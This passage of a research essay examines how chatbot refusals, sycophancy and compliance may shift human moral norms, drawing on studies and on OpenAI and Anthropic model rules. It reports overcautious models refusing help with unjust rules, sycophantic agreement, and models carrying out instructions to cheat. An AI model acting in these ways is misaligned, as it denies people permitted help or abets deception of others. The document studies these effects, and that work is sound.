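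A vague goal contains no improper request for a machine to refuse. But the agent could point out that the quickest way to reach 4.8 is to invent reviews, and ask whether she wants that. Honesty was about 60 points higher when people had to spell out the cheating than when they only set a goal, so asking might prevent a lot of dishonesty without changing anyone's morals. Like Pepper's question about the computers, though, it could imply that the agent is willing. Adding that it won't invent reviews would remove that risk.

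### What a prohibition changes

Köbis and colleagues next had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. The researchers then gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 human agents, whom they paid to comply.

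Human and machine agents both followed honest instructions, but the machines were more likely to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. Later tests added three more models and a tax game, in which players declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

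The tax game also gave some evidence that people ask machines for slightly more dishonesty. On average, participants wanted human agents to declare 85% of their income and machines to declare 83%. This difference was statistically significant, but it is tiny compared with the difference between what the human and machine agents did.

The researchers also tried to make the models refuse by adding a general reminder about honesty and harm, a reminder that misreporting in this task is dishonest, or the explicit prohibition "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The explicit prohibition worked best at the end of the request, where it cut the odds of compliance by about 99% in the die game, and an equivalent prohibition cut them by 94% in the tax game.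 General reminders were weaker, which is a problem for developers because they can't write a separate prohibition for every way of cheating. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

These prohibitions could not have influenced the people who wanted to cheat, because the researchers added them to instructions that participants had already written. The results show that a developer can reduce a machine's cheating, but not whether the machine's refusal would make people less inclined to cheat.

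The rest of the evidence on norms is just as thin. People who used the dial may have thought cheating was as wrong as everyone else did, but found it easier to do. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions but found no clear pattern. In both the die and tax games with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. That doesn't suggest they had come to like cheating through a machine, although they may just have found delegating not worth the trouble. A better test would end with ten more rolls that everybody reports personally. If using the dial had weakened the norm, the people who used it should lie more about these rolls than the control group.

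Dishonest people may also respond to a refusal by turning to another agent. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

### Do compliant machines change what people expect of each other?

Compliance could also affect norms unrelated to the request. A person who spends hours a day giving orders to a chatbot might become ruder to colleagues, even if every order is innocent. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues propose that this happens and call it *norm leakage*. Norm leakage is the reverse of the CASA paradigm, in which people treat computers with the manners they use with other people.

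On their account, users first discover that blunt commands work as well as polite requests. Developers train models on users' ratings, which reward agreement, so the models seldom push back. Users therefore get used to a partner who is highly competent but has no wishes of its own. Eventually they expect the same from people, and a colleague who says no starts to seem unreasonable. Gu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and its steps have very different support:

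| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People are blunter with machines than with people | Experiments |
| Dealing with a machine can affect how people treat others soon afterwards | Experiments |
| Compliant machines have more of this effect than machines that resist | Theory |
| The effects accumulate into lasting habits | Theory, with weak indirect evidence |
| Machines that set limits protect their users' manners | Proposal |

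The clearest experiment cited is by Tey and colleagues, who had a total of 1,261 people work with GPT-4. Some participants believed it was an AI, and others a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI made more demanding requests and later judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). This is good evidence of a short-term spillover, but both groups worked with the same model, so a difference in how compliant it was can't explain the result.

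Some other evidence concerns machines that were uncooperative or unfair. In a study of 4,171 people playing economic games, Harrell and Traeger found that bots which refused to cooperate made people less cooperative with humans afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish human wrongdoers. These results support the general idea that behaviour spreads from machines to people, but they complicate the claim that compliance is the problem. Machine refusals might also make people less helpful, unless people can tell a principled refusal from a selfish one.

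Gu and colleagues rely mainly on a four-week study for long-term effects. In that study, people who used AI more also socialised less. The study had no group without AI, and the correlation may arise because lonely people use chatbots more.

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing the central claim, because they varied how agreeable the chatbot was. After one conversation with the agreeable version, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18, compared with the neutral version). After three weeks, they were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.5 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). But they spent as much time with other people as before and showed no loss of intellectual humility.

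There is some evidence that agreeable machines change what users expect of people, but these expectations aren't necessarily norms. Someone can predict that her sister will be slow to understand her without thinking that her sister *ought* to agree. The study also didn't measure whether anyone treated other people worse.

Gu and colleagues recommend "respectful resistance", in which a model is polite without flattering and objects calmly when a user is demeaning. They acknowledge that this design could have unintended effects and needs testing. Researchers could give people either a fully compliant assistant or a politely resistant one for several weeks, then pair each person with a human colleague who turns down a request. If norm leakage works as proposed, the people who used the compliant assistant should react worse to the colleague's refusal.

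## From single conversations to a whole population

If a chatbot's objection makes one café owner a tenth of a standard deviation stricter about fake reviews, nobody in her town will notice. But more than a billion people use a small number of AI models, and small shifts in the same direction could add up. *Aggregate influence* is the change in a population's norms that results from many separate conversations with the same few models. Lyu and colleagues think that even modest shifts in moral reasoning could affect public attitudes to questions such as how to allocate healthcare. This is a conjecture, because their experiments followed individuals, but we can use simple arithmetic to work out what it would take.

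### How small shifts could add up

Suppose that each month a share *p* of people hears a chatbot object to fake reviews. The objection makes each of them stricter by *d* standard deviations, and a fraction *r* of any shift survives from one month to the next. The average shift across the whole population is then

this month's shift = *r* × last month's shift + *pd*

The shift stops growing once people lose as much of it each month as new conversations add. Setting this month's shift equal to last month's gives the long-run average:

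*S* = *pd* / (1 − *r*)

If *p* = 0.2, *d* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the average shift in the first month is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations. In the second month, half of that remains and new conversations add another 0.04, for a total of 0.06. The shift reaches 0.07 in the third month and eventually levels off at 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08.

Suppose that people's views follow a bell curve and that half of them find fake reviews acceptable. The shift of 0.08 standard deviations would lower that share from 50% to about 47%. If only 1% of people hear the objection each month, the long-run shift is 0.004 standard deviations, and the share falls by less than 0.2 percentage points.

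These are illustrations, but *d* and *r* have some basis in experiments. A *d* of 0.2 is about the shift that a bare recommendation produced in the laptop experiment. For *r*, the differences between Lyu and colleagues' two groups shrank to 59% and 74% of their original size in two weeks. At that rate, 32% to 53% would remain after a month. Those shifts came from long discussions, so an *r* of 0.5 is probably generous for a two-sentence refusal.

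### How many people hear an objection?

The share *p* depends first on how many people use chatbots. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* reported in July 2026 that roughly one in eight people online opened ChatGPT in a given week. By December, OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that this count may include some people several times if they have more than one account or device.

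Any effect on a whole population also depends on how often chatbots refuse. In Pasch's data from Chatbot Arena, 2.66% of nearly 100,000 responses were ethical refusals and another 3.21% were technical refusals. Current rates in everyday use could be quite different, because the models are now old and people who visit a website for comparing chatbots may test the limits more than ordinary users do.

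Still, the figure allows a rough calculation. If a typical user makes 100 requests a month and refusals fall on users at random, the chance of hearing at least one ethical refusal in a month is 1 − 0.9734¹⁰⁰, or about 93%. But few of those refusals will be about fake reviews. About one ethical refusal in 12 would have to concern fake reviews for 20% of users to hear that objection each month, or one in 265 for 1% of users to hear it.

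Even one in 265 seems high for such a narrow topic. If only one in eight people online uses the chatbot, 1% of users is about 0.1% of everyone online, and the long-run shift is about 0.0005 standard deviations. In a country with 100 million people online, evenly split on fake reviews, about 20,000 more of them would come to disapprove, too few for any opinion poll to detect.

Refusals probably aren't spread randomly across users, either. Pasch counted responses, not people, so his figures can't show whether most users hear an occasional refusal or a few users hear nearly all of them. If all the refusals went to 5% of users, the other 95% would hear none, however often the chatbot refused. The formula would also miss that those users heard many refusals, because it counts each person only once a month.

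Refusals could have a larger effect if people learn something more general from them than the wrongness of one act. For example, refusing to write fake reviews and refusing to help someone sneak a pet into a rented flat might both suggest that people should stick to the rules. If 93% of users hear some ethical refusal each month, and each shifts their general attitude to rules by only 0.02 standard deviations, the long-run shift among users is 0.93 × 0.02 / 0.5, or about 0.04 standard deviations. That is ten times the effect on the single norm when 1% hear the objection. So refusals probably have a tiny aggregate influence on any one norm, but they might have more influence on an attitude that thousands of them convey. Whether people generalise this way is unknown.

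### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every objection has the same effect, but in reality the effect *saturates*. A person who already considers fake reviews completely wrong can't become any stricter, and one who has heard the same objection 20 times may stop paying attention. Both would make the long-run shift smaller.

Some people may also react against refusals and become more lenient. If 60% of listeners become 0.2 standard deviations stricter and 40% become 0.2 more lenient, the average shifts by only 0.04 standard deviations, but people in the population now disagree more.

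The café owner might also repeat the chatbot's point to another owner, who would then be influenced without hearing a refusal. If each standard deviation of change in one person eventually produces *c* standard deviations of change among the people they talk to directly, and those people pass it on in turn, the total shift is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *c*). With *c* = 0.2, the shift would be 25% larger. Conversation can also undo the effect, for example if the other owner replies that everybody writes their own reviews.

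Finally, many people won't accept the first answer. They may rephrase the request or try another chatbot, and if that works, they have heard a machine object and then seen one comply. Suppose half of the people who hear the objection then get their reviews, and the help makes them 0.2 standard deviations more lenient. The average effect falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Pasch's data can't show how often this happens, since he excluded conversations of more than one turn, about 14% of the total, partly because they might contain attempts to get round a refusal. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives may affect whether users revise their plans, stop trusting the model or reword the request, but they studied only the models' side of the exchange.

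### Why shared errors add up

People have always given each other moral advice, and much of it has been bad. A chatbot's mistakes could matter more than a friend's because many more people hear the same mistakes.

Suppose 10,000 café owners each ask a different friend how wrong fake reviews are, on a scale from 1 to 7. The friends' answers miss the right answer by about one point, some too high and some too low. If these errors are independent, they nearly cancel, and the average is off by about 1 / √10,000 = 0.01 points. If all 10,000 owners instead ask the same chatbot and it is one point too strict, the average is off by a full point.

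Human errors cancel only partly, because friends grow up in the same culture and read the same news. If the errors of any two friends have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error in the average of *n* answers is

√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

With *ρ* = 0.1 and 10,000 friends, this comes to about 0.32 points. Even a weak correlation prevents most of the cancelling, so one chatbot and many friends differ less than they first seem to.

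A chatbot's answers also vary, as ChatGPT's contradictory advice on the trolley problem showed. This random variation cancels out across users, as the friends' errors do, and only a consistent lean adds up. That consistency is an advantage if the lean is in the right direction, as it would be if fake reviews really are as wrong as the chatbot's answers imply.

So it matters whether models consistently lean the wrong way. Researchers have found that models tend to defend rules whether or not the rules are just, and that they are biased towards saying no or doing nothing. Both tendencies could affect refusals.

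### Rules that don't deserve obedience

The philosophers Pattison, Manuali and Lazar call the first of these "blind refusal". To measure it, they had a language model write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In some requests, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, its content was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the person had a good reason for an exception. The rules in this second group include a housing policy that discriminates against families and a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. An automated check removed cases in which a politically moderate observer wouldn't immediately see the problem.

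The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. The models failed to help with 75% of the requests to get around an indefensible rule. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels but did not help the user do what they had asked about. The researchers designed every request to involve breaking a rule, so the figure is not an everyday refusal rate.

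The danger of helping explains only part of this. Another automated check flagged 57% of the requests about indefensible rules as needing knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to defeat a security system. The models still failed to help with 60% of the requests it didn't flag.

The word "blind" is a slight exaggeration, though. The models helped with 25% of the requests to get around indefensible rules and 4% of the requests to get around fair ones, so the fairness of the rule made some difference. Another language model judged that 56% of the refusals concerning indefensible rules seriously considered whether the rule deserved to be followed. Human reviewers found this less often, so the true share is probably lower.

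Nobody knows what listeners conclude from such a reply. A tenant who hears that a rule is unfair, but that the chatbot still can't help her break it, might decide that people should obey even unfair rules. Or she might conclude that the company behind the chatbot is afraid of lawsuits, or become angrier at the rule. A language model wrote the requests and no tenants took part, so the study shows that models tend to favour obedience, but not that hearing their refusals leads people to favour it too.

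The models also differed widely. Grok-4 helped with 58% of the requests involving indefensible rules, and the most restrictive version of GPT-5.4 helped with 8%. So in at least half of these cases, someone turned away by that version of GPT-5.4 could have gotten help from Grok-4. But Grok-4 also helped with a third of the requests to break *fair* rules, so switching to it would also help people with bad reasons. As long as people use a mixture of models, they won't all encounter exactly the same errors.

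Pattison and colleagues describe another way refusals could affect a society, even if they persuade no one. Much practical advice about dealing with absurd or unjust rules is in public forums, where anyone can later read the questions and answers. If people take these questions to chatbots instead, and the chatbots refuse, the archive stops growing. This would partly affect descriptive norms. People who read a forum full of tenants quietly ignoring a ban on visitors learn that this is common, whereas someone who asks a chatbot in private learns nothing about what other tenants do and may come to think that nearly everyone obeys. They put this forward as a possibility and did not measure any decline in the forums.

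### Saying no and doing nothing

Suppose one of the café owner's employees discovers the fake reviews and wonders whether to report them. She could ask a chatbot "Should I report this?" or "Should I keep quiet about it?" A chatbot biased towards *inaction* would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, advising her to keep quiet either way. A chatbot biased towards the word *no* would answer "no" to both, so its advice would depend on how she phrased the question.

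In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found both a bias towards inaction and a bias towards "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), describes four studies. The first compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas where a harmful act would do more good than harm, models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The second study found this preference and the bias towards "no", and the third found both in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

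404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in the Reddit dilemmas, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points depending on whether a question asked about doing something or not doing it. For the four models tested, the difference ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. On questions about making a personal sacrifice to help others, people chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

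The fourth study compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots and suggested that this training causes the biases. If so, companies that train their chatbots in similar ways may produce similar biases, and using several chatbots would protect people less than if each company's chatbot had different biases.

A bias towards inaction accumulates across a population however people phrase their questions, but a bias towards "no" accumulates only if most people phrase the question the same way. If half of all employees ask whether to report and half ask whether to keep quiet, a bias towards "no" pushes the two halves in opposite directions and largely cancels out. Similar phrasing may be common, since someone considering an act will often ask whether to do it.

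*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models with a different method, using two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the model must choose whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he is about to kill the deer, and the model must choose whether to stop him. Answering "no" to both questions leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and has it killed in the second, so the answers can't reflect a stable view about what should happen to the deer. Answering "yes" to both is just as inconsistent, but favours action.

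| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 42.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 |

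The last column matters most for aggregate influence. A model that answered by tossing a coin would answer "no" to both a quarter of the time and "yes" to both equally often, so its advice wouldn't push the public either way. Seven of the eight models leaned towards inaction, while Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action. Within each family, the larger model had the smaller lean. None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so current chatbots may well lean less.

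The dilemmas also exaggerate the problem, because Lee and colleagues chose ones on which moral theories disagreed. The models answered "no" to both questions in about 30% of these dilemmas on average, compared with about 17% in random samples from the full set of 657.

Another limitation of the design is that "no" always means inaction, so a model with a habit of saying "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction. Models do seem to have this habit. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, as people often do in surveys, and found the opposite. When the researchers replaced neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" in English, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. To separate the two biases, Lee and colleagues could add versions of each dilemma in which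 "yes" means inaction, such as asking whether to let the friend carry on.

Refusals and these two biases may come from a similar caution, though a chatbot that advises against reporting fake reviews isn't refusing to help. That caution could shift norms in an odd direction, because the café owner would hear that fake reviews are wrong while her employee would hear that it is best not to interfere.

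### When a court moves a norm

Human institutions also tell whole populations what is acceptable, and researchers have measured the results. In June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a right to marry. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the ruling. After the ruling, people's estimates of how many other Americans supported same-sex marriage rose, but their own attitudes did not change.

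The same researchers had run an experiment before the ruling. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, participants read an invented expert opinion that a ruling in favour was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought others were more supportive and became more supportive themselves. Personal attitudes therefore shifted in the experiment but not after the real ruling. Tankard's explanation is that opinions are tied to other beliefs, such as religious ones, which make them hard to change. Most research on refusals measures personal judgments minutes after a machine has spoken, so it may also find shifts that don't occur outside the experiment.

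If chatbots affect norms the way the Court did, surveys should measure changes in what people think *others* approve of. By Bicchieri's account, such changes would be enough to change behaviour. But a chatbot's refusals are private. After *Obergefell*, everybody knew about the ruling and knew that others did too. The café owner doesn't know how many other owners have heard the same objection, so she has less reason to think that opinion around her is changing.

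Later research suggests that publicity may matter more than the institution's verdict. In 2022 the Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, by Clark, Paluck and colleagues, found that after the ruling people thought *more* Americans supported abortion rights, but that the ruling did not directly affect their own opinions about abortion. The researchers attribute the change in perceived support to the extensive coverage of people who opposed the ruling. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, members of the research team add that the shift after a draft of the ruling leaked was half as large as the one after *Obergefell*, and that the celebrations in 2015 may have caused some of the change usually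 credited to *Obergefell* itself.

By the same reasoning, a refusal might influence perceived norms most when it becomes public. If people share a screenshot of a chatbot refusing a harmless request and thousands mock the refusal, readers may conclude that the public is more permissive than they had thought.

An institution's verdict can also provoke resistance. A study by Eric Hehman and colleagues tracked anti-gay bias across the United States as states legalised same-sex marriage. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* says that bias fell more sharply in states that legalised it themselves. In the 15 states that hadn't done so before the Supreme Court required it, bias had been falling but then rose, according to Inverse. These are associations, and the 15 states differ from the others in many ways. But if bias fell in some states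 and rose in others, that could help explain why Tankard and Paluck found no overall change in attitudes.

A chatbot's objection is more like a ruling from outside than a law passed by people's own representatives. It may seem especially foreign to users far from the company that trained the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* says that use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries. The same refusal could therefore reinforce a local norm in one place, contradict one in another, and provoke a backlash in a third.

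### Homogenisation and lock-in

The average shift can hide *homogenisation*, a loss of variety in what people think. Suppose one café owner rates the acceptability of fake reviews at 1 out of 7 and another at 5, and each moves a tenth of the way towards a chatbot's rating of 3. They end up at 1.2 and 4.8. The average is still 3, but the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 3.6. The chatbot that argued everyone in Hong Kong towards the middle of the scale would have this effect if millions of people used it. A refusal that pushes everyone equally far in the same direction would leave the gap unchanged.

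*Value lock-in* is the more serious worry that a society's values could stop changing, or become very hard to change. Under the accumulation formula, objections alone seem unlikely to cause it, because the shift fades unless something keeps renewing it. If *r* = 0.5 and chatbots stop objecting, an average shift of 0.08 falls to 0.04 after one month and to 0.0025 after five.

One candidate is a loop between people and models. Developers train models on people's writing and on their ratings of answers. If chatbots make people stricter, the next models may learn from stricter people and object more forcefully. Suppose each standard deviation by which the public has become stricter makes the next objections stronger by *k* standard deviations. The long-run shift is then

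*S* = *pd* / (1 − *r* − *pk*)

With the earlier values and *k* = 1, the shift rises from 0.08 to 0.13. It would keep growing until saturation only if *pk* were at least 1 − *r*, which here requires a *k* of at least 2.5. If 1% of people heard the objection each month, *k* would have to be at least 50. The loop therefore adds little unless the effect is already large.

Lock-in is easier to imagine if *r* is close to 1, and a social norm could keep it there even if individuals forget what the chatbot told them. Once most café owners believe that other owners disapprove of fake reviews, they will tend to voice disapproval themselves, which confirms the belief and can sustain the norm after its original cause is gone. The loss of public forums would also be hard to reverse, because people can't later look up advice that nobody wrote down.

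### How to detect an effect

A developer could test for influence on a whole population by varying its chatbot's refusals from town to town. Suppose the chatbot refuses all requests to write fake reviews. In 75 randomly chosen towns it also explains why such reviews are wrong, and in 75 others it gives no reason. Comparing whole towns would capture the effects of people talking to each other, which an experiment on individual users would miss.

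After six months, researchers would survey residents of each town, including those who never use chatbots. They would ask how wrong it is for a café owner to post fake reviews, and how many local people would disapprove. If non-users changed too, the effect must have spread by word of mouth. The variation in answers within each town would show whether opinions had become more alike. To measure conduct, researchers could use review websites' figures on how many fake reviews they removed.

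If the true difference between the towns were 0.08 standard deviations, the survey would be feasible. By the usual formula, it would need 16 / 0.08² = 2,500 people in each group. Residents of the same town tend to give similar answers, so each additional person from that town adds less information. With 50 people per town and a correlation of 0.01 between neighbours' answers, the survey would need 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49 times as many people, or about 3,700 per group, which is about 50 in each of the 150 towns.

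If the true difference were 0.004, the same formula would require a million people per group even before this adjustment. A survey that found no difference could therefore rule out a shift of several percentage points but not a very small one. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting a shift in attitudes that are common to many refusals. They could vary how the chatbot responds to requests about unfair rules in general, and ask residents whether a tenant may ignore a housing policy that discriminates against families.

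Swapping the two groups of towns after the survey would show how quickly the effect fades, and so provide a measured value for *r*. The developer's logs could supply *p* and the share of people who reword a refused request. They wouldn't show who had gone to another company's chatbot, so several developers would have to take part, or the survey would have to include a question about it.

A cheaper approach would follow Tankard and Paluck and survey the same people before and after a public event, here the release of a model that refuses differently. GPT-4o usually refused without giving a reason, while most newer models give an ethical one. Researchers running a monthly survey through such a change could have looked for a break in the trend among that chatbot's users but not among users of its rivals. New models differ from old ones in many other ways, so a break would be weaker evidence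 than a difference between randomly chosen towns. But researchers could start such a survey without any company's permission, and new models arrive every few weeks.

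## Responsibilities of developers, users and public bodies

Developers have to decide how their chatbots refuse long before anyone can run surveys like these. The size of the influence matters less to that decision than one might expect.

Suppose a moral objection moves each listener by *d*, and the chance that the objection is right is *q*. Moving someone towards the right view does *d* of good, moving them away from it does *d* of harm, and annoying them costs *a* either way. On average, the objection is worth making if

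*qd* − (1 − *q*)*d* > *a*, or *d*(2*q* − 1) > *a*

If *a* is 0.05 and the chatbot is 99% likely to be right about fake reviews, an influence of 0.2 makes the objection worthwhile, because 0.2 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.196, which is more than 0.05. An influence of 0.02 is too small, because the product is then only 0.0196. If the chatbot is as likely to be wrong as right, the product is zero however large the influence is. If it is usually wrong, more influence means more harm.

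Developers should mostly try not to annoy people if the influence is small, and take more care over which norms their models support if it is large. The size of the influence is still largely unknown, but developers can already separate the questions on which they are very likely to be right from all the others. The formula leaves out the value many people place on making up their own minds. The café owner might reasonably object to a chatbot steering her, even in the right direction.

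### Why no reply is neutral

Developers cannot build a chatbot with no moral influence, because every reply sends some signal. If a café owner asks for fake reviews, a chatbot that writes them may imply that they are acceptable, and so may one that asks whether the customers should praise the coffee or the cakes. The owner learns from a refusal that somebody objects. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took even neutral replies as approval.

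OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the company's statement, from early 2025, that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". An error message is probably the reply least likely to send a moral signal, but people would not pay for a chatbot that gave error messages, and a fake one would be a lie.

Still, some replies influence people more than others, and some influence is easier to notice and dispute. In their commentary on talking robots, Williams and colleagues recommend that a robot check what listeners might infer from a sentence before saying it. A chatbot could do the same before asking about the cakes.

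### Should machines take a moral position?

Jackson, Williams and their colleagues think that since machines will influence people's morals anyway, designers should make sure they do it well. Williams and colleagues argue that a robot that responds carefully to a sexist remark can show that the remark matters, and so improve the moral climate of its team. It is hard to object to designing machines that reinforce norms against fraud, theft and violence.

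A widely shared norm can still be wrong. When Gallup first asked Americans about same-sex marriage in 1996, only 27% thought the law should recognise it. A chatbot built that year to reinforce shared norms would have reinforced the majority's view and perhaps slowed the change that followed. Developers could limit this reinforcement to norms that almost every society accepts, but most people already hold those firmly. However, people who ask for fake reviews may hold the norm against them less firmly than most.

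Williams and colleagues also advise designers to keep robots to topics on which the designers can guarantee responsible communication, and to have robots profess ignorance about others. This works for a robot that fetches cups but is much harder for a general chatbot, which people can ask about anything. Their 2023 advice to avoid using large language models for robots' speech would rule out chatbots altogether.

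Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl worry that if people follow one sentence of moral advice as readily as a full argument, chatbots give developers "considerable power over our moral judgments". In their first trolley paper, they suggested that a chatbot should decline to take a moral side and ideally give the arguments for both sides. By their next experiment, in May 2023, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer recommended either option.

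They also explain why this won't work in general. Many everyday decisions involve moral dilemmas, and a chatbot may not recognise them. If it did recognise them all, it would have to decline so often that it became "fairly useless". The café owner asks for five reviews without raising a moral question, and the chatbot has to either write them or decline. Presenting both sides would also be misleading here, because it would suggest that reasonable people disagree about whether deceiving diners is acceptable.

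A developer could accept that chatbots must sometimes refuse and ask only that they do so without judging anyone. This case is strongest when the user is vulnerable. Li and colleagues argue that negative framing can make such people feel ashamed or provoked, which undermines the purpose of refusing. They want developers to test whether refusals suit their context, as well as whether models refuse at all, but they don't want every moral reason removed from refusals.

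A refusal less judgmental than that would leave out the moral reason, which is the part that could change the owner's mind. A partial solution is to judge the act, not the person. "Fake reviews mislead people choosing where to eat" and "you shouldn't have asked me that" express the same disapproval, but only the second is about her. Li and colleagues' category of "negative stance" covers criticism of either the act or the user's intent, so we can't tell from their counts how often models already make this distinction. No one has tested whether making it leaves listeners more willing to accept the moral reason.

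Krügel and colleagues prefer to educate listeners so that they understand how chatbots work (digital literacy) and have firm moral convictions of their own (ethical literacy). The advantages of this approach are that it protects people from bad advice from friends and advertisers as well as machines, doesn't depend on any company's good intentions, and leaves the decision with the person who has to live with it.

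The evidence for digital literacy is discouraging. Krügel and colleagues' participants followed advice they knew came from ChatGPT, and warning banners didn't weaken a flattering chatbot's influence. A course of education might do better than disclosure or banners. Ethical literacy is more promising in principle, but somebody has to decide what to teach, and a school system that tries to give children firm convictions faces the same questions about its authority as a chatbot developer does. Firm convictions could also make people ignore a refusal when it is right.

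Users have responsibilities even without any training. If the café owner posts fake reviews, she is responsible for deceiving her customers, whether a chatbot refused, complied or encouraged her. A developer whose product makes the deception easier can also be at fault.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution. OpenAI's approach to moral influence has changed. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the default behaviours in the first version, from 2024, including "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In that version, OpenAI also told its models to keep refusals short and never preach. By February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering users with an agenda.

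In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to everyone affected and following relevant social and professional norms. These two values could conflict over fake restaurant reviews, because the owner makes the choice but diners are affected by it.

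OpenAI's updated Model Spec gives some guidance on how to treat someone who may be making a mistake. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI uses the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made, because that risks "paternalism or worse".

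Pointing out overlooked consequences is still a way of trying to change someone's mind. The model has to choose which consequences to mention, and the choice is partly moral. It could truthfully tell the café owner that diners might feel cheated, which draws her attention to a norm, or only that review sites might catch her, which draws her attention to a risk.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. He also points out that the five values often conflict. OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. If this extends to refusals, models may well moralise less, since people seem to dislike moral refusals more than almost any other reply.

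The document's most relevant passage on influence at scale is one of its "red lines". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. According to Mowshowitz, the red lines didn't change in 2026. But they concern what people use a model for. If millions of honest refusals gradually make the public stricter about rules, nobody has used the model to manipulate anyone, so the promise doesn't clearly apply.

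Anthropic addresses accidental influence more directly in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. It warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore asks Claude to offer balanced information, encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own opinions. It also considers it a fault to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance or to be condescending about their ability to make informed decisions.

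Anthropic lets Claude decline without giving a reason, but Claude is supposed to be open about the fact that it is declining. It isn't supposed to give a deliberately weakened answer while implying that it has done its best. This would rule out some of the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues' participants liked so much.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check refusals against a rule, but good character might cope better with unforeseen cases. Neither company's document is evidence of what its models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In Li and colleagues' sample, which included models from both companies, most refusals gave an unrequested ethical reason.

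### Safe completions

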